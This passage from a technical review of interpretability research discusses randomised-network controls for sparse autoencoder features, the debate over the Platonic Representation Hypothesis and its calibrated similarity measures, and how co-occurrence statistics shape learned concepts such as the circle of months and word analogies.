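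Some directions kept a meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs, in all four collections, the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. If the ordering were random, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million.

Researchers can make the problem worse by choosing which neurons to show. In a network with thousands of neurons, a few will look clear by luck, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers may pick these out, even unintentionally, and read their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with a Rorschach test. They also describe experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and because people find edges meaningful,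 they looked right whatever the network was doing.

A striking neuron may also matter little to its network. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron that tracked sentiment in a text model. Another team found that removing it had little effect on the model's ability to detect sentiment. In their own experiments, Leavitt and Morcos penalised image classifiers for having neurons that responded selectively to one class, and performance often did not suffer. These results count against treating displayed neurons as typical or necessary. They don't explain high scores on randomly chosen neurons, because those neurons weren't picked for being striking.

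### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the deflationary explanation directly. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

- the model's original starting weights, from before training;
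- new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings kept. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each token when it enters and leaves the model.

In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

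The team trained sparse autoencoders on layers of every version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge which marks were in the right place.

Features from randomised networks scored about as well as features from trained ones in the larger models, but worse in the smallest. Scores fell close to chance when the input was noise. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised networks about equally well.

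A simple calculation suggests how a network that has learned nothing could contain readable features. Suppose that a representation x combines a few active features, with strengths z and directions D, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder may be able to find them again. Real layers are not purely linear, but in the team's toy experiments random networks mostly kept this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

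The examples fit this account. Features in the randomised networks responded to single words or fragments, such as "small", "tasks" or "trainers". Llama's labels could make these features sound broader than they were. The label for the "small" feature included "Adjectives describing size", though the strongest examples all contained the word "small". Text is already divided into words, many of which stand for human concepts, so some match exists before the network has learned anything.

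One measure still separated trained from randomised networks. For each feature, the team worked out the share p of its activation that fell on each token, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −sum of (p × log p)

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in randomised ones. Only trained networks had features that covered many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The comparison with randomised networks therefore makes an average description score much weaker evidence, but it does not account for the more abstract features, which most need explaining.

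Two earlier studies, one using models of chess games and the other a one-layer language model, had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that other researchers accepted the results of Heap and colleagues but attributed them partly to the automated scoring. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises the related problem that a score based on a written description mixes the quality of the description with the clarity of the feature.

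### A dead salmon and a statistical test

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that such results point to a general weakness in the field. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar analysis on a randomised BERT and found directions that correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

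Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that particular error. It does not help when a probe does far better than guessing on both trained and randomised networks. For those cases they propose applying the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculating:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means random weights rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

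The test compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies on three kinds of probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the randomised networks. This is probably because random weights still preserve which words a review contains, and words like "awful" indicate its sentiment. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did distinguishably better than the randomised networks.

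The third probe, on Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In this test, the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

In this set-up, the control removed the whole sentiment result and much of the other two. But the test measures how much the network's training has added, so a concept that fails it may still be present in the network. Méloux and colleagues note that the layers that failed on parts of speech do contain that information, because much of it is already available in the token embeddings.

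### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries reproduced a similar share of the variation, but this is weak evidence that they found the model's own features.

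The team then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction was random. In another, the inputs that activated each feature were largely random. The table shows scores from 0 to 1. Designs and settings differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random activation patterns |
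|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Selection also affects the result in the second row. The test picks the best feature for each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, which is large enough that some will match by chance.

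A third version, in which directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points, came closest to full training. It scored 0.79 for reproducing activations, up to 0.78 for changing facts, and 0.88 for descriptions, where full training scored 0.90. The 37-degree limit still leaves room to learn, because random directions in a space this large are usually almost at right angles to each other. These results therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, and the fully random versions did clearly worse on two of the three tests.

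Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. Other checks support that criticism. Chanin audited a standard set of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, on Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features.

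These findings weaken the claim that a dictionary lists the model's own units. They do much less to weaken the claim that the model represents human concepts, because Gemma was trained, and even random directions can pick up concepts present in its activations.

### Interventions, random directions and unseen text

Interventions are the best defence against the claim that the match exists only in the observer's mind. Leavitt and Morcos praise an experiment in which researchers found groups of neurons in an image generator and used them to control whether windows or people appeared. An observer's interpretation could not have caused those changes in the images. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) agrees that causal methods lead to more testable claims, but adds that the same unit must be identifiable each time, the effects must be predictable, and the criteria for success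 must be clear. Dictionaries that share 30% of their features hardly meet the requirement that the same unit be identifiable each time.

An edit can also succeed without identifying the features the model uses. In the fact-changing test, a program searches for features to swap so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Success shows that the model's representation of the country can change separately from that of the language, which is a real match with human concepts. But the nearly random dictionary did as well as the trained one, so success doesn't show that the model uses the dictionary's features.

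Redundancy can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Méloux and colleagues describe a system in which two neurons copy the input and the output is on if either neuron is on. Removing one neuron doesn't change the output, so an explanation that mentions only one of them, whichever it is, works perfectly. Switching on each neuron while the input is off shows that both can affect the output.

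Neurons match human concepts more often than random directions do in some studies, but not in others. *Network Dissection* found far fewer matches after rotating the axes, even though it kept the same list of concepts and the same lenient threshold. Those choices may have inflated the total number of matches, but they cannot explain why the neurons had more matches than the rotated directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for neurons in BERT. However, the neurons they studied were single coordinates of BERT's final representation, which belongs to the residual stream, so their result does not directly apply to neurons in MLPs.

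Tests on unseen text guard against labels that fit only the chosen examples, and the neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues did well on such tests. But the unseen text needs to come from different sources, because more questions from Quora would have confirmed that neuron 221 was about songs. Repeating the tests on an untrained version of the model would also show how much of the success comes from neurons that just respond to particular words.

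## Do different networks arrive at the same representations?

Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. This doesn't require naming any concepts, so a researcher's choice of labels can't create the agreement. If separately trained networks keep arriving at similar representations, the cause must be something they share, such as the world their data describe or the way people train them.

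### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in architecture, training task and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality behind them.

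To measure agreement, the team used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they listed the k inputs whose representations lay closest to it in one network, made the same list for the other network, and calculated:

overlap = (number of inputs on both lists) ÷ k

If k is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a harbour have three pictures in common, the overlap is 0.3. They then averaged the overlap over all the inputs. To compare an image network with a language model, they gave the image network a picture and the language model its caption.

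They first compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 other classification tasks had representations more similar to each other's. They then compared language models with image networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k set to 10, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the image networks. The match was closer for CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions, but weakened after CLIP was trained further on image labels alone.

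The highest score between the two kinds of network was 0.16, meaning they shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), because each input's ten neighbours are chosen from 1,023 other inputs. The agreement was well above chance, but most of the neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

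They proposed three causes for the convergence. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for a network trained on many tasks. Larger networks can express more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one, and if there is a single best one, they will converge on it. Finally, training tends to find simple fits to the data, and they expected this bias to strengthen with network size, keeping large networks from settling on different and needlessly complicated solutions.

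They also described an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Every event in it has exactly one picture and one sentence, and training makes the similarity of two observations depend on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

similarity of a and b = log(P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))) + constant

Replacing each picture with its sentence doesn't change these probabilities, so an image network and a language model would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information. When they made the captions more detailed, agreement between the networks rose.

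Networks that do a task well may still not converge on the same representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which representations can converge perfectly. Most of the lowest-loss solutions do not share a representation, so convergence depends on training favouring the ones that do.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the threshold for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they had. With a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Image classifiers depended less on the penalty. After training on 250,000 pictures without it, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours near the output. Many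 tasks and greater capacity may narrow the choice of solutions, but in the simplest networks a bias in the training procedure has to determine which solution is learned.

### Agreement by chance

Neighbour overlap is one of several measures of similarity. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' full tables of similarities between inputs, including those between unrelated things. Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, mattered.

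Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA gives wide networks high scores partly by chance. Two unrelated representations with d neurons each, tested on n inputs, get a score of order d/n. Each extra neuron adds chances for coincidental correlations, and CKA sums their squares, which can't cancel out. For two sets of random numbers, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Real activations are less random than this, but a wider network can still score as more similar to every other network just because it is wider. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

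Choosing the best-matching pair of layers inflates any similarity measure, including neighbour overlap. A network with 32 layers and another with 24 have 768 possible pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper networks have more pairs, so their best scores are higher even if depth is unrelated to agreement.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random caption, and repeating the entire analysis, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time, and calculated:

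calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold became 0, and a perfect score remained 1. The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language networks from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. As the language models became more able, the networks agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

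The correction therefore doesn't undermine the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, because they used neighbour overlap. It does weaken the broader interpretation, that the networks' representations become alike as a whole. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which things they represent as near each other.

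### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer. When the captions are shuffled, the best score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level. Those layers therefore tend to set the threshold, even if the real agreement lies elsewhere in the network.

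Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's best score is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38, for the small model and 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31, for the large one. The large model scores higher before calibration and lower after it, although the layers that produced its 0.55 may have had a low chance level.

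The team tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, which is 1 if every larger model scored higher and −1 if every larger model scored lower.

| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
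| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that whether the networks' overall geometry converges is still an open question.

That seems right, but their results also give reasons to doubt the trends in general. Two of the families had only three sizes of model each, too few to establish a trend statistically. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the direction of the trend also depended on whether the researchers clipped extreme activations before the comparison. Without clipping, the trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, even though neighbour overlap had survived calibration.

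### How detailed the agreement is

The original test may also have been too easy. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be another vehicle, and two networks may both pick it because nothing is closer. In a collection of a million, an image network can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their matches differ even though both are reasonable.

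In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. With k still at 10, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between image networks and language models was stable only when k grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

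Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. Agreement rose as captions lengthened, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image networks. The team also examined 55 language models and found that the trend of 2024 had partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense. But on tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models no longer agreed more with image networks as their scores improved.

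Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the test, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much less between two image networks, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random starting weights. So a finer test doesn't have to lower the score, and the steep fall between images and text fits the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues that image networks and language models differ in the details.

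In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected to the Aristotelian hypothesis on other grounds in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* Neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores distances, while CKA compares all the inputs and uses distances. If a trend survives under one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason. They therefore built a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances. For each network, they linked all 1,024 inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that connects everything with the shortest total length. They then counted the links that two networks' trees shared.

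After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size across the 204 pairs. The researchers then gave each shared link less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. In one setting, where a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to about 39%, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. Stricter rules would be expected to lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with model size. The team concluded that networks converge much more on which things are related, both nearby and across the entire collection, than on distances.

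The evidence for the wider structure is weaker than it looks, because every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by image and language networks, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but with no clear trend with size. For now, the evidence is strongest for shared neighbourhoods, which are much coarser between images and text than within either.

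### Shared attributes

Networks could share neighbours but not distances if they represent the same attributes with different strengths. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a representation this way:

representation = sum of (strength × direction) over the attributes present + noise

The input alone determines which attributes are present, but the strength and direction with which each is represented depend on the network. Two photographs that both show a dog, a beach and a ball share many attributes, so they should be neighbours in any good network. The distances between photographs will still differ if one network represents dogs more strongly and another represents beaches more strongly.

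To test this, the researchers took 30 representations from 24 models of images, text or both, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each one. They measured how much an input's nearest neighbours overlapped between pairs of models, in both the original representations and the sparse features. The overlap was usually greater in the sparse features, especially between images and text. Most of the few exceptions were between models of the same kind of data.

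They also paired the features of two dictionaries to make the total match as close as possible, then repeated the pairing after shuffling the inputs. The real match exceeded the shuffled ones by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out coincidence, but the match could still be far from complete, since even a modest effect can be that many standard deviations from chance in a large data set. Shuffling the inputs also can't show how much of the match comes from training. Sparse autoencoders can find readable features in randomised networks too, so a comparison with untrained models would make the result more convincing.

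Networks may disagree partly because they have too little data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, and the pattern fitted an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word that appears four times as often has half the error. The trend also held among words of the same part of speech and among words that the models process as a single token.

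### Agreement between single features

Two networks can represent the same inputs as similar and still have very different neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. The researchers correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the copies over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that a neuron in another copy consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, which suggests that the features easiest for people to describe are more likely than most to recur.

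*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study of five newly trained copies of the model, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them stay universal later in training. Removing them raised the loss significantly, so they are more than by-products. But there are few of them, which counts against the strong version of universality.

Counting matching neurons may underestimate how much two networks agree, because they could represent the same feature along different combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders can't easily settle this, because even dictionaries trained on the same network can differ as much as Paulo and Belrose's did. So an overlap of only 30% between two networks' dictionaries wouldn't by itself show that the networks differed.

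The results of Bangachev and colleagues are compatible with this instability, because their test of neighbours doesn't require two dictionaries to contain the same features. One dictionary might have a single feature for dogs while the other has several for different breeds, and both could place most dog pictures near one another.

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) extracted concepts from one image network and tested how well a sparse linear model could predict the strength of each concept from another network's activations, rather than matching two dictionaries directly. In one comparison, both networks represented a background of sky, but only one clearly represented the tail of a blue jay. The researchers warn against judging by the top images alone, because the images that activate a concept most strongly can be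 the same in two networks even when the concept's strength differs on all the others. To test whether a difference between the networks affects their decisions, they also put the predicted strengths back into the first network and checked whether its decisions changed.

### From agreement between networks to agreement with people

The usual measures of similarity can't detect whether a network represents familiar concepts separately. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the first network had one neuron for colour and one for shape, while the second had only mixed neurons. A person could easily interpret the first network's neurons but would struggle with the second's. In the first network, a red square is 2 units from a red circle and about 2.83 from a blue circle. In the second, these distances are about 2.83 and 4. Every distance is larger by the same factor in the second network,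 so CKA and neighbour overlap with k set to 2 both give the two networks a perfect similarity score.

Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activations appears for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Two networks with this pattern would agree perfectly under either interpretation. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the pattern, which is close to Freiesleben's test of functional role.

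They direct this argument at the claim that networks are converging on reality, but it applies equally to the claim that networks are converging on human concepts. Networks may also learn similar representations because people build them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Either habit could make networks more alike, and imitating human reasoning could also make them more like people, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

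Some features recur across networks but don't match concepts that people already had. Some of the universal neurons in GPT-2 switch off attention heads, the components that move information between words, and others make the model's next prediction more or less certain. These neurons are human-interpretable in the looser sense, because researchers can describe what they do, but their functions are internal to a language model.

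Better image networks agree more with one another, but in the studies that Muttenthaler and colleagues reviewed, they often agreed less with people.

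## Do the statistics of the training data explain the concepts?

Separately trained networks usually learn from similar data, so the simplest explanation for the concepts they share is that the data already contains them. For example, animals have more in common with one another than with plants, and people mention skiing more often near "December" than near "August". If such regularities match human concepts, almost any system that picks them up will form concepts that people recognise. Researchers have made this idea precise enough to predict how a network's representations should be arranged.

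### Broad categories before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It is a deep linear network, which means that it has two layers of weights with nothing but multiplication between them:

predicted properties = W₂ × W₁ × item

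A single layer could compute the same function, but the second layer changes the order in which the network learns.

The network has to learn a table with items along one side and properties along the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites the table as a sum of modes:

table = sum of (strength s × pattern over properties × pattern over items)

Each mode links items to properties that tend to go together. In a slightly extended version of the researchers' example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode covers growth, which all four share. The next separates the animals from the plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

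If the weights start small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the network learns each mode independently. Let a be the amount of a mode that it has learned so far, and τ a constant that depends on the step size. Then:

growth of a = 2 × a × (s − a) ÷ τ

Growth is slow while a is tiny, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s, so the learning curve is S-shaped. Starting from a small value ε, the time needed to get within ε of s is:

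learning time = (τ ÷ s) × ln(s ÷ ε)

In a network with one layer, the growth is just (s − a) ÷ τ, and the learning time is τ × ln(s ÷ ε). With ε set to 0.01, the example gives these times:

| Mode | Strength s | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary and salmon | 1.00 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
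| Oak and rose | 1.00 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The two-layer network learns the difference between animals and plants well before the difference between a canary and a salmon, because more of the table depends on it. The one-layer network learns everything at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues proved that the same order holds for larger data sets with a tree-like structure, and they note that children also tend to learn broad distinctions first. The two-layer network also makes childlike mistakes. After it has learned about animals but before it can tell birds from fish, it predicts to some extent that salmon can fly.

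The theory also suggests why networks would learn "dog" but not "red thing that cannot swim". A category is learnable only if enough items share enough properties to stand out from the noise:

coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the category × properties they share) ÷ √(all items × all properties)

The network does not learn a category whose coherence is below 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish it from noise. Much the same reason may explain why people have a word for dogs but none for red things that cannot swim.

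But people wrote the table using properties they already recognised, such as "has petals", so the network only had to group these human concepts into larger ones. The theory also leaves the hidden layer free to rotate, so it predicts recognisable directions but doesn't explain why single neurons line up with them, as *Network Dissection* found in image classifiers.

### Why the months form a circle

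Ordinary text doesn't come with a table of properties, but researchers can count which words appear near which others. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used such counts to explain three findings about language models: their representations of the months form a circle, those of historical years form a curve, and a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities. For each pair of words i and j, the team calculated a normalised co-occurrence:

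M = (P(i and j) − P(i) × P(j)) ÷ (average of P(i and j) and P(i) × P(j))

P(i and j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and lies between −2 and 2. If a pair appears three times as often as it would by chance, M is (3 − 1) ÷ 2, or 1. This is close to the value given by the measure of similarity that Huh and colleagues used in their idealised world, which is log 3, or about 1.1.

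Programs such as word2vec use co-occurrence to give every word a fixed vector, called a word embedding. Earlier work had shown that these embeddings approximately consist of the strongest eigenmodes of the matrix that holds M for every pair of words. An eigenmode is a pattern with one number per word that keeps its shape when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in size. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue. A word's coordinates in the embedding are then:

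coordinate = (the word's number in the eigenmode) × √(size of the eigenvalue)

An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues.

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. April and June co-occur about as strongly as September and November. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes their co-occurrence. When the symmetry holds around a closed loop, the eigenmodes are waves, and most come in sine and cosine pairs with equal eigenvalues. Plotting a slow sine wave against its cosine gives a circle.

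Four seasons are enough to see this. Suppose that the co-occurrence is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Take the pattern that gives winter 1, summer −1 and the other two 0. When the matrix multiplies it, winter gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, summer gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and spring and autumn each get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The pattern is the same but 0.8 times as large, so it is an eigenmode with an eigenvalue of 0.8. The pattern that contrasts spring with autumn has the same eigenvalue. A pattern with the same number for every season has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. After scaling each pattern to a length of 1, the coordinates are:

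| Season | Eigenvalue 2.2 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The equal pair places the seasons in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.63. The last coordinate raises winter and summer a little and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months have the same saddle shape when researchers plot them in three dimensions.

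Years don't form a cycle, so their strongest eigenmodes trace an open curve, and the weaker ones add ripples. A linear probe can read the year from a few of the slowly varying eigenmodes, because a weighted sum of them approximates a straight line. The strongest eigenmodes for places should likewise vary slowly across the map.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings from English Wikipedia and with the language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve. The strongest modes for US states also varied slowly across the map in these models and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns passages of text into vectors. The team judged the agreement mostly by comparing plots. Some of Gemma's structure came from how it splits text into tokens. Years that shared their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar representations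 because Gemma processes each digit separately. For the states, the team left out Gemma's strongest mode because it mainly tracked whether a name had two tokens.

### Deleting the link between months

If the circle depended on months appearing near one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment Karkada and colleagues edited the matrix instead. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

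The months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between their new vectors came close to the co-occurrences that the team had deleted. The information came from other words, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

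The mathematics explains why the circle is robust. If the time of year influences N words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to N. The edit changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large N is, so it hardly affects the strongest modes when there are enough seasonal words. On this account, the circle reflects the time of year, a latent factor that influences many words at once.

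This is good evidence that the geometry doesn't depend on a few direct associations, but the team didn't train a language model on the edited data. Deleting whole sentences would also have been a stricter test, because it would have removed any seasonal words in them. Chiang and colleagues deleted whole sentences in a 2020 study of word analogies and found that the analogies still held.

### Parallelograms and family trees

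In word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the four words' vectors roughly form a parallelogram. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assuming that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby.

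Suppose that changing a word from male to female makes "her" four times as likely to appear nearby, whatever else the word means. "Her" is then four times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king", and near "woman" as near "man". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in both cases the change adds log 4 to the log probability of "her". When this holds for all the surrounding words, the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

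The model predicts that embeddings built from the logarithm of co-occurrence will handle analogies better than embeddings built from the raw ratio, because combinations of attributes create extra modes in the raw ratio that spoil the parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", and the logarithm did better. Accuracy also fell very little when they set to zero the co-occurrences of word pairs that made up an analogy, such as "king" and "queen".

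The researchers took the idea of attributes from psychology experiments in which people describe words by listing features. Their model explains why an attribute would have a consistent direction, but it assumes that the attributes people recognise are the ones that shape the text. It also has no good way to handle words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

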